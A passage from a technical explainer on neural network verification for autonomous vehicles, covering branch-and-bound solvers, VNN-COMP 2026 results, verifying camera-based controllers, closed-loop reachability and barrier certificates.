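| Triangle relaxation | 0.236 | No |
| Splitting the unstable ReLU | 0.3 | Yes |

The 0.35 in the second case is lower than necessary because it comes from x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.6, where z₂ is negative. To exclude such inputs, α,β-CROWN uses the condition z₂ ≥ 0 in the bound. In this case, y − βz₂ is at most y for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on y − βz₂ is also a lower bound on y. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.4, the true minimum for the case.

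For larger networks, a typical solver repeats the following steps:

1. Search for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs. If one turns up, stop.
2. Compute bounds for the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Split the problem in two, either at an unstable ReLU or by cutting the range of one input.
4. Compute bounds for each part and discard the parts where the property is now proved.
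5. Split the remaining parts again, until none are left, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

Once the solver has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is linear and the solver can decide it exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

The parts are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands simultaneously.

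What to split depends mainly on the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 parts. Doing the same for 20 inputs gives more than a million, so splitting ReLUs is usually better for image networks. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, splits inputs for smaller networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

### What the 2026 competition measured

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, which the competition calls instances. The organisers ran all thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost and presented the results in July. Each benchmark's designers chose its time limits. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080.

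| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Queries settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of them a competition organiser, created Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It received no penalties in the regular track, while eight other tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

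SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample by following the network's slopes, then tries bound propagation. It never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting matters much more for finding proofs than for finding counterexamples.

Nearly a third of the queries came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences and have 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, so 94% is not a good estimate of the chance that α,β-CROWN will settle a query about a vehicle. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91% and SuperSimple's to 32%.

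The choice of queries also affects the shares. A benchmark entered the regular track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. The designers of two image benchmarks removed queries that basic bound propagation could prove, which left a harder set. The vision transformer benchmark also leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so it would rarely reveal that a tool had wrongly reported a proof. This makes it hard to interpret the result of one tool, ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's queries, while no other tool reported more than 123.

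Many of the regions are very small. One benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a car's camera moves on a bumpy road. The time limits were also short, at 20 seconds for safeNLP and 100 seconds for several image benchmarks. A manufacturer could let each important query run for a week, which might settle some that timed out. But it might have thousands of queries to rerun after every change to the network.

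The extended track included a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, which is closer to what a vehicle needs. α,β-CROWN resolved all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query received both a proof and a counterexample, possibly because the rules tolerate small numerical differences.

### How far conventional solvers suffice

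General-purpose SMT and MILP solvers are enough for small networks and some medium-sized ones. Most image networks need a specialised tool, as do large input regions in which hundreds of ReLUs are unstable.

SMT solvers are the first to fail as networks grow. In Katz and colleagues' comparison on two ACAS Xu networks, z3 and CVC4 solved none of the eight queries, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. They attribute this to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is slower than rounded arithmetic. An SMT solver is still convenient for a network with a few dozen ReLUs, such as the 45-ReLU network that Zucker checked with z3. It can also combine the network with other logical conditions without special software.

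Tjeng and colleagues showed that MILP solvers can handle larger networks if the bounds are tight. Their networks had thousands of ReLUs, mostly stable. With the loose bounds in Katz and colleagues' comparison, Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split a ReLU into cases.

These comparisons date from 2017, and general-purpose solvers have improved since. None of them entered VNN-COMP 2026 as a separate tool, so its results do not measure the current gap. Li and colleagues say that SMT and MILP methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

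Specialised tools still use conventional solvers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds and then passes the problem to a MILP solver. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear programs and learns from conflicts, a technique taken from SAT solvers. Another tool, Bright, can pass individual branches to a MILP solver. Of the top four tools in 2026, only PyRAT does not list Gurobi as a requirement.

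| Task | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A few dozen ReLUs, combined with other logical conditions | SMT solver |
| A ReLU network with tight bounds and few unstable ReLUs, or one inside a larger linear model | MILP solver |
| A binarised network | SAT solver, or one that accepts "at least D of these" directly |
| A controller the size of ACAS Xu, with a wide input region | Specialised verifier |
| An image network, or thousands of queries | Specialised verifier with a graphics processor |

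The boundaries between these rows are rough.

### Why size predicts little

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the larger ones were not always harder to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
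| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. For the much smaller traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any of their properties.

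The size of the input region can affect solving time more than the size of the network does. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around one point for the same ACAS Xu network, with five limits on how far each input could change. The proof took 14,560 seconds with a limit of 0.1 and 6 seconds with a limit of 0.01.

Difficulty also depends on how the weights represent the function. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same properties harder to prove. An engineer can therefore estimate difficulty by counting the unstable ReLUs in the region being checked and measuring how far the first bound is from the required limit.

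### What to do with each verdict

An "unsatisfiable" result proves the property for the model, provided the query is correct and the solver has no bug. The engineer should first check that the region is not empty, then save the query with the exact network file, the solver version and its settings. For an important property, running a second, independently written tool is worthwhile.

The next step is to measure the margin. In the braking example, the engineer could raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.29 and still get a proof, but a limit of 0.31 would produce a counterexample. The engineer can vary the size of the region in the same way. Katz and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu network kept its advice around one point when the inputs changed by up to 0.025, but not when they could change by 0.05. A property that holds with almost no margin may fail once the vehicle's computer rounds its numbers.

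If the solver reports "satisfiable", the engineer should run the original network on the counterexample and convert the inputs to physical units. What to do next depends on the cause:

- If the violation disappears in the original network, there is an error in the translation, or the substitute model is too coarse.
- If the situation is impossible on the road, the region needs another constraint. For the following-distance controller, the closing speed cannot exceed the car's own speed unless the car ahead is reversing, so the engineer could add r ≤ v.
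- If the situation is possible and the behaviour is acceptable, the property is too strict.
- If the behaviour is dangerous, the network needs retraining.

One counterexample does not show how common the fault is, so the engineer can split the input region and run the query on each part to find which parts contain the fault and which are safe. The engineer can then add inputs from the unsafe parts to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the earlier proofs on it.

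A timeout or "unknown" leaves the property undecided. It is not weak evidence of safety, because the solver may simply have failed to find an existing counterexample. There are several ways to make progress, and the cheaper ones should come first:

1. Run a dedicated search for counterexamples. SuperSimple's results suggest that even a basic search finds most of them.
2. Try another tool, or switch between splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs.
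3. Tighten the bounds, for example by solving linear programs for the hidden nodes or using multi-neuron relaxations.
4. Divide the region into smaller parts and run them separately, making sure that together they cover the whole region.
5. Prove a weaker limit, if the vehicle's requirement leaves room for it.

If only a few small parts remain undecided, the engineer can exclude them from the claim. The car must then check at runtime whether its inputs fall in one of those parts, and switch to a safe fallback if they do.

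### Training for easier verification

When these steps fail, the manufacturer can train a network that is easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error at individual examples, while certified training also reduces a bound on the worst error in a region around each example. At every training step, it computes this bound by interval arithmetic or a similar method and adjusts the weights to lower it. The resulting network usually has tighter bounds.

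Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training for the six image classifiers in the earlier trial of 60,000 properties. The table shows the results for each network on 10,000 test images. ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and "proved" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timeouts |
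|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first two rows show how timeouts can hide a network's true robustness. The wide network's proved share is 5.76 percentage points lower, but its timeout rate is 7.75 points higher. A longer time limit for α,β-CROWN might show that the wide network is the more robust of the two.

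Training for larger changes reduced the timeouts but also the accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy between ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Lower accuracy accounts for some of the drop in timeouts, because an image that the network misclassifies needs no proof. But the timeout rate also fell among correctly classified images, from 7.9% to 2.3%.

Timeouts also use a lot of computing time. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts in the trial add up to about 35 days if the queries run one after another.

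Certified training can also target a controller's safety property. The drone controller in the competition was trained using branch and bound, and the network being checked also includes a model of the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 stability properties and found counterexamples to the other 12.

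## Handling components that take camera images

Certified training reduces the computation needed for some proofs about image networks, but these proofs only cover small changes to particular photographs. A vehicle requires broader properties, such as "when the road bends right, the network never outputs a hard left steering command". As with the lane detector, nobody knows how to specify the region of pixel values for such a query.

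The number of inputs is the other difficulty. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that guides an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) A controller that received the aircraft's position and heading directly would have two inputs. Even with images of only 8 by 16 pixels, this one has 128, which is too many for a verifier to work through by splitting the input ranges.

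An engineer could avoid defining the region by letting every pixel take any value. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that this always produces counterexamples. Experts reject these images because they are so unlike anything a car would see. Some have no texture at all.

### What a pixel-perturbation proof covers

Local robustness avoids both problems by starting from a real photograph and limiting how far each pixel may change. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how little this can cover. Real signs vary in shade, colour and viewing angle, and other objects may partly hide them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's properties let each pixel change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If an image darkens by 20%, a pixel with a value of 200 drops by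 40, well over the largest limit. A sticker on one corner of the sign would usually exceed that limit too.

Even so, no tool proved any of these properties, and proofs would not have addressed a larger weakness. One of the three networks recognises 96.45% of German test signs but only 81.50% of Chinese signs from the classes that the two datasets share. Local robustness covers only small pixel changes, and Chinese signs differ from German ones by more than that.

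Tools did much better on a simplified version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. The benchmark's designers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network that takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. It divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in total. Each property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, the network still detects the same object with enough confidence in at least one box. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, and no tool found a counterexample.

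This condition is too weak for a car to rely on alone. One correct box out of 845 satisfies it, even if another box marks a pedestrian who isn't there. The condition also applies only to the network's raw output, not to the software that turns overlapping boxes into a list of objects.

When a network outputs a position instead of a class, even tiny changes to the image can make a verifier's limits on the output too wide to be useful. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to guide a small robot car along a road made of Lego plates. The network takes a grey image of 112 by 112 pixels and outputs the coordinates of the centre of the path. For one image, they used the tool NNV to compute guaranteed limits on the output. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limits on the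 horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107. With a change of 0.01, they were 1 and 112, the full width of the image.

Bukhari and colleagues take these ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. They may be right, but guaranteed limits can be much wider than the true range, so these ranges don't prove it. Training the network with the robustness property as a penalty did not tighten the limits. Bukhari and colleagues also point out that proofs around known images give no real guarantee for images the car has not encountered.

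### Replacing pixels with fewer variables

To prove something about a whole situation, the engineer has to describe it with fewer variables than the image has pixels. The four main ways to do this each rely on a different assumption.

| Approach | The solver's inputs | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Position, heading and a few variables for appearance | The generator can produce every image the camera will take |
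| Camera model | Position and angle of the camera | The model of the scene, lens and lighting is right |
| Cut at an inner layer | The values of some nodes near the output | A trained classifier recognises the situation, and the values stay within recorded limits |
| Error model | The true state and an error | The measured errors also hold on the road |

### Joining an image generator to the network

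A generator is a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained theirs as part of a generative adversarial network. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

Their generator takes the aircraft's sideways position p, its heading error θ and two latent variables. These are numbers with no fixed meaning that account for other changes in the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They built the model in four steps:

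1. They recorded 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft was up to 11 metres from the centre line and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it.
2. They trained a convolutional generator on these images. They then trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 nodes to imitate it, because most verification tools could not handle the original.
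3. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input, which gave a joined network with four inputs.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell, over all values of the latent variables.

The controller estimates the position and heading from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle:

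steering angle = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The verifier minimises and maximises this expression. The resulting limits, combined with a model of the aircraft's motion, prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing outwards. These results apply only to images that the generator can produce.

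*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) gives the size of the original images as 200 by 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 values, and lists the reduction to 128 among the simplifications that made verification tractable. The controller itself takes the reduced images, so the proof applies to the function it computes. But a network that has to spot pedestrians would need far more pixels. The joined network later became the subject of the LinearizeNN benchmark.

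VNN-COMP 2026 also includes a generator for road scenes. It creates an image from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four variables for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. Each query limits the five inputs to small ranges and checks that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the true distance. Of the 21 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. For each counterexample, somebody has to look at the image to find out whether the second network estimated the distance wrongly or the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

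### A generator for driving images

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a similar idea to steering a car in the CARLA simulator. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image from 5,120 grey pixels to eight numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Joining the decoder to the controller gives a network with eight inputs.

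Unlike the runway generator, this decoder has no input for position or heading, so the engineer cannot specify a range of positions. Parameshwaran and Wang instead group the images by steering command and encode each image as a point. For each group, they keep the points within two standard deviations of the average, take the smallest convex shape that contains them and enlarge it slightly to form a region. One property requires that the controller never steer left in the region for right turns. Another requires steering values between 0.1 and 0.4 throughout the region for commands in that range.

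They checked five such properties on two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. α,β-CROWN proved all ten in less than a second each. (Their tables mark a proved property as "SAT", the opposite of the VNN-LIB convention.) They then retrained the autoencoder with brightened, darkened or blurred images, and 45 of 50 further checks succeeded. NvidiaNet failed the same property three times, twice with changed brightness and once with blur. ResNet18 failed two properties, both when brightness could vary from 50% to 150% of the original.

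One weak point is that Parameshwaran and Wang assume the controller gives nearly the same output for a reconstructed image as for the original. They aim for a difference of about 1% but do not prove a limit. Their theorem that checking the joined network is equivalent to checking the controller therefore holds only for decoded images.

The second concerns the regions, because their formula groups images by the command the controller itself gives. If the controller wrongly steered left on a right-hand bend, that image would land in the group for left turns, and the check could miss the error. Elsewhere they describe the labels as the simulator's recorded commands, which would avoid this problem. An engineer who copies the method should use labels from a source other than the controller.

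### Deriving images from camera geometry

If the scene is known in detail, an engineer can calculate the images instead of training a network to imitate them. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal distance u from the centre of the image:

u = fX/Z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a lane marking 1.8 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead appears 18 pixels from the centre of the image. If the car drifts half a metre towards the marking, the offset falls to 13 pixels. The solver's input is the camera's position, and the geometry determines the pixels.

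The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 does this for an indoor robot. Its designers calculate images from a dense cloud of measured points in a room. They shift or rotate the camera slightly and record the smallest and largest value of each pixel. In the query, each pixel can take any value between those limits. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. But the camera movements are tiny. With f = 100, a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, one of the benchmark's examples, would move a point near the centre of the image by less than a thousandth of a pixel.

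Larger camera movements are difficult because setting separate limits for each pixel discards most of the geometry. When a camera moves, all the pixels along an edge change together, but the query allows any combination of pixel values within those limits. A proof therefore also has to cover images that no camera position could produce. Keeping the exact formulas would avoid this, but they involve division, and which objects hide others depends on the camera's position.

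Katz, Corso and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no exact mapping from position to image. The approach suits simpler surroundings. Bukhari and colleagues describe an example by Sun and colleagues in which a robot uses lidar to navigate among flat-sided obstacles. The proof does not cover rain, glare or a dirty lens unless the engineer can model them too.

### Cutting the network at an inner layer

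Cheng and colleagues, researchers at DENSO, fortiss and Audi, studied an Audi-developed network that takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction it should face there. The network serves as a standby for another system. Their method picks a layer near the output, ignores the layers before it, and treats the values of its nodes as the solver's inputs. The solver therefore analyses only the last few layers, however large the image is.

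The engineer still has to state which values those nodes can take. Cheng and colleagues ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each node. These limits were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring nodes. If two nodes both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, separate limits would still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. The limit on the difference excludes this.

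The solver also needs a definition of "the road bends right". For this, Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier that takes the same inner nodes and learns from images that people have labelled. The query then looks for node values that meet three conditions:

- They lie within the recorded limits.
- The classifier's output is "bends right".
- The network's output is "steer far left".

If there are none, the property holds, provided the classifier is right and the values stay within the limits on the road.

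Using images from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The classifier also failed for some other situations. When trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than random guessing. Layers near the output tend to keep only the information that the output depends on, so a classifier there may not recognise a situation that doesn't affect the output. An engineer could cut the network at an earlier layer, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse.

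A classifier that makes mistakes also weakens the guarantee. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows the situation but the classifier misses it, and they call the result a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. This figure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those that show the situation. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and γ is 1%, the guarantee has probability 99%, but the proof doesn't cover one in ten images of right-hand bends.

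### Replacing perception with an error model

The engineer can also leave the perception network out of the solver's model entirely. In its place, the model contains the true state plus an error, as in the cross-wind example. In the taxiing example, suppose the estimated position is off by at most 0.5 metres and the heading by at most 2 degrees. With angles in degrees, the steering angle is then off by at most

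0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees

This keeps the model small, but the proof depends on the error bound being correct. A solver could prove a bound for generated images by computing the range of the network's estimates in each cell. For real images, the bound usually has to come from tests. If none of 10,000 independently chosen images exceeds the bound, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of images from the same conditions would exceed it. At 100 frames per second, the apparent rate of the lane detector discussed earlier, 0.03% is one frame every 33 seconds.

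If the perception network sorts images into categories, a confusion matrix can replace the error bound. The matrix is a table that counts how often the network gives each output for each true category. The example below uses made-up numbers for a network that reports which part of the runway the aircraft is on.

| True position | Output "left" | Output "centre" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
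| Left | 950 | 45 | 5 |
| Centre | 20 | 960 | 20 |
| Right | 5 | 45 | 950 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a system is to reach a given state, can combine these probabilities with a model of the aircraft's motion to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway. Unlike a bound, this method allows for occasional large errors, but the result is no longer a proof that covers every image.

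The simplest version of this method assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which can make the result far too optimistic. In the table, the network misreads an aircraft on the left 5% of the time. If errors were independent, the probability of five misreadings in a row would be about 3 in 10 million. But successive frames are almost identical, so glare that causes one misreading will probably cause the next four, and the true probability could be close to 5%. This matters for requirements like the one by Shahbeigi and colleagues, which limits the number of consecutive frames with a large error. An engineer can reduce the problem by counting errors over short sequences of frames and making separate tables for conditions such as sun and rain.

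The rates estimated from these counts are also uncertain. Five errors in 1,000 images are consistent with a true error rate between about 0.16% and 1.2%, so the engineer should repeat the calculation with the less favourable values.

### Whether the proof carries over to real images

The main objection to the generator approach is that its proofs cover only images the generator can produce. In the taxiing study, even the images used for comparison came from a flight simulator, so there are two gaps, one between the generator's images and the simulator's, and another between the simulator's images and a real camera's.

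A poor generator can make the proof easier. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second version of their small generator directly against the discriminator, and it appeared to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A controller that failed whenever a dash was in view could have passed a check based on that generator. The generator they chose erred in the other direction, often producing distorted images when its latent variables were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8.

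The generator's gap was measured by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The chosen generator came closer to the training images than the faulty one did. In its worst match, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly different angle from the one in the training image.

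This is a good way to compare generators, but it doesn't show that the generated images cover all real ones. The comparison uses the same images that the generator learned from, all from one stretch of runway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. A small average distance also doesn't limit how far any single real image can be from the generated ones. Even if an engineer could show that every real image is within a distance r of some generated image, the property would have to hold for every image within r of every generated one. That query has 128 more inputs, one for each pixel, which brings back much of the difficulty that the generator was meant to remove.

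A statistical guarantee can cover nearly every real image instead of every one. The engineer collects new images not used in training and counts how many lie within r. The arithmetic is the same as for the error bound, so if all 10,000 images in a sample lie within r, at most 0.03% of real images are uncovered, at 95% confidence. The sample has to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, and a new camera or a different season could invalidate the result. The sample is also most likely to miss the rare scenes that worry safety engineers most.

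In the inner-layer approach, a runtime monitor in the car can check whether each new image's node values lie within the recorded limits. If they do, the solver's result about the last layers applies to that image, even if the training data contained nothing like it. However, the monitor does not check whether the classifier is right. The classifier might fail to recognise an unfamiliar right-hand bend even when the node values are within the limits, and the proof would not cover that bend.

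If the values fall outside the limits, the car needs a safe fallback. Narrow limits would trigger it often, while wide limits make the property harder to prove. Monitoring would take more computation with a generator, because the car would have to search for the generated image closest to each camera frame.

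## Proving a property of the vehicle and not only of the network

A proof about a network covers one calculation at a time, so it may not rule out a collision that develops over many. One property of the following-distance controller was that it brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more when the gap is at most 10 metres and the closing speed is at least 5 metres per second. Suppose the car ahead drives at a steady speed, the gap is 10 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second. If the controller brakes the car at exactly 4 metres per second squared throughout, it satisfies the property, but the car needs a gap of 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. It hits the car ahead at a closing speed of about 4.5 metres per second.

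To rule out the crash, the engineer has to include the car's motion in the proof. Each output of the network changes the car's speed and position, and these determine the network's next inputs. This circle is the closed loop:

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), N(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, such as the gap between the two cars and their speeds, and N is the network. The letter f now stands for the motion of the vehicle and its surroundings.

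The reachable set R(t) contains every state that the closed loop can be in at step t if it starts from a state in the set R(0). If none of the sets R(0), R(1), ..., R(T) contains a collision, the car is safe for T steps. To prove safety for unlimited time, the engineer looks for an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

### Following a set of states step by step

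Reachability analysis computes the sets R(t) one after another. An exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the engineer computes an enclosure, a simpler set that certainly contains R(t). A single step has three parts:

1. Pass the current set through the network to find which outputs are possible.
2. Pass the states and outputs through the equations of motion to find the possible next states.
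3. Enclose these next states in a simple shape, such as a box, and start again from there.

If the enclosure includes states the car can't reach, the next step treats them as reachable, so the errors can build up. Suppose x is a car's position in metres from the centre of its lane, the network's output is N(x) = −0.5x, and the next position is x + N(x), so the car halves its distance from the centre at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these two ranges as if they were independent gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps of this calculation, the enclosure reaches almost 58 metres to each side, while the car is within a millimetre of the centre.

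The mistake was ignoring that the output depends on x. Putting the network and the motion into one model, with a shared variable for x, gives the correct range. But boxes can also lose the connection between two state variables. If a car's sideways velocity is always the negative of its position, the next step takes it to the centre. A box with both values between −1 and 1 also contains the state with position 1 and velocity 1, from which the car would move to position 2.

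Encoding several steps in one model preserves such connections. The model must then include a copy of the network and the equations of motion for every step, so it soon becomes too large for the solver.

### Polyhedral enclosures

The motion of a car is not linear, so a MILP cannot describe it exactly. In the unicycle model, a simple model of a car, the forward position changes at a rate of v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ the direction of travel. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, built a tool called OvertPoly that replaces such expressions with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. It works as follows:

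1. Bound each curve of a single variable, here the cosine, from above and below with straight segments.
2. Combine these into upper and lower bounds for the whole expression at the points of a grid over v and θ.
3. Join the grid points into triangles and give each triangle a variable that must be 0 or 1, which selects the triangle containing the current state. The expression can take any value between the bounds on that triangle.
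4. Add the network, using the big-M constraints for its ReLUs. Minimise and maximise each state variable at the next step, which gives a box.

Multiplication is the weak point. Suppose v is between 10 and 12 and c, the cosine, is between 0.98 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a product between 9.8 and 12, and OvertPoly's basic method applies these limits at every corner of the grid cell. At v = 10 the product can't exceed 10, but the enclosure allows 12. A finer grid would help, and so would the inequality

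v·c ≤ 10c + v − 10

which is true throughout the cell and gives at most 10 when v = 10. It is one of four such inequalities known as the McCormick envelope. On the unicycle model, the envelope reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% after only five steps, while the running time rose from 20 to 24 seconds.

The table compares OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, an earlier MILP-based tool, and with CORA, which passes sets through the system without solving a MILP. The last column compares the sizes of the final sets.

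| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | OvertPoly's set compared with OVERTVerify's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% larger |
| Adaptive cruise control | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 4.8 s | 1.5% larger |
| Cart (TORA) | 562 s | 984 s | Not proved | 3.5% larger |
| Unicycle car | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | Crashed | 59% larger |

Akinwande and colleagues claim that OvertPoly significantly improves on existing tools in both time and precision. Their results support the precision claim only against CORA, because OVERTVerify produced a tighter set than OvertPoly on every benchmark. CORA's sets were much larger, but the team ran CORA at the lowest precision that was enough for a proof. They also say that OvertPoly was about 1.8 times faster than CORA on the cart, but CORA never proved the cart property, and the ratio matches a comparison with OVERTVerify's time.

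The tradeoff between speed and precision becomes sharper with more state variables. On an aircraft model with six state variables, OVERTVerify took more than three hours to encode three steps together. OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20 steps, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's. The running time can also depend mostly on the network. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new network of the same size for the cart, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2 seconds.

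These proofs cover only short drives from limited starting conditions. The unicycle proof shows that the car reaches a target area within 10 seconds if it starts inside a 5 by 5 centimetre area, with tiny ranges for direction and speed. Covering one square metre would take 400 such proofs, or about 18 days of computing at the same rate, and other directions and speeds would need more. The cruise control proof assumes a starting gap of 79 to 100 metres and a car ahead that always follows the same braking command. It covers 5 seconds, or 50 time steps, whereas an hour's drive would take 36,000.

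### Certificates for unlimited time

An invariant avoids the long calculation. In the lane example, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, because every position in it leads to one between −0.5 and 0.5. Checking one step is enough, because a car that starts in the range is still there after one step, so it is there after two, and so on for as long as it drives. The cross-wind proof works the same way.

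The set of all safe states is usually not an invariant. A car moving at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 1 metre away has not collided yet, but it will. The engineer needs a smaller set that leaves out the states from which a collision is unavoidable. A certificate is a function that describes such a set.

A barrier function h is positive or zero on the chosen set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition that Li and colleagues give for a fixed controller is

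rate of change of h ≥ −α·h, wherever h ≥ 0

for some positive number α. Well inside the set, h may fall. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not, so the state can't cross.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance, v the speed and a the acceleration that the network commands. Take h = d − 2v, so that the set contains every state in which the obstacle is at least two seconds away. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a, so h changes at the rate −v − 2a. With α = 1, the condition becomes

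a ≤ (d − 3v)/2

At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the obstacle, the network must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. At 40 metres, it may still accelerate. Checking this requirement is an ordinary query about the network, with two inputs and a linear condition, but a successful check proves that the car never hits the obstacle.

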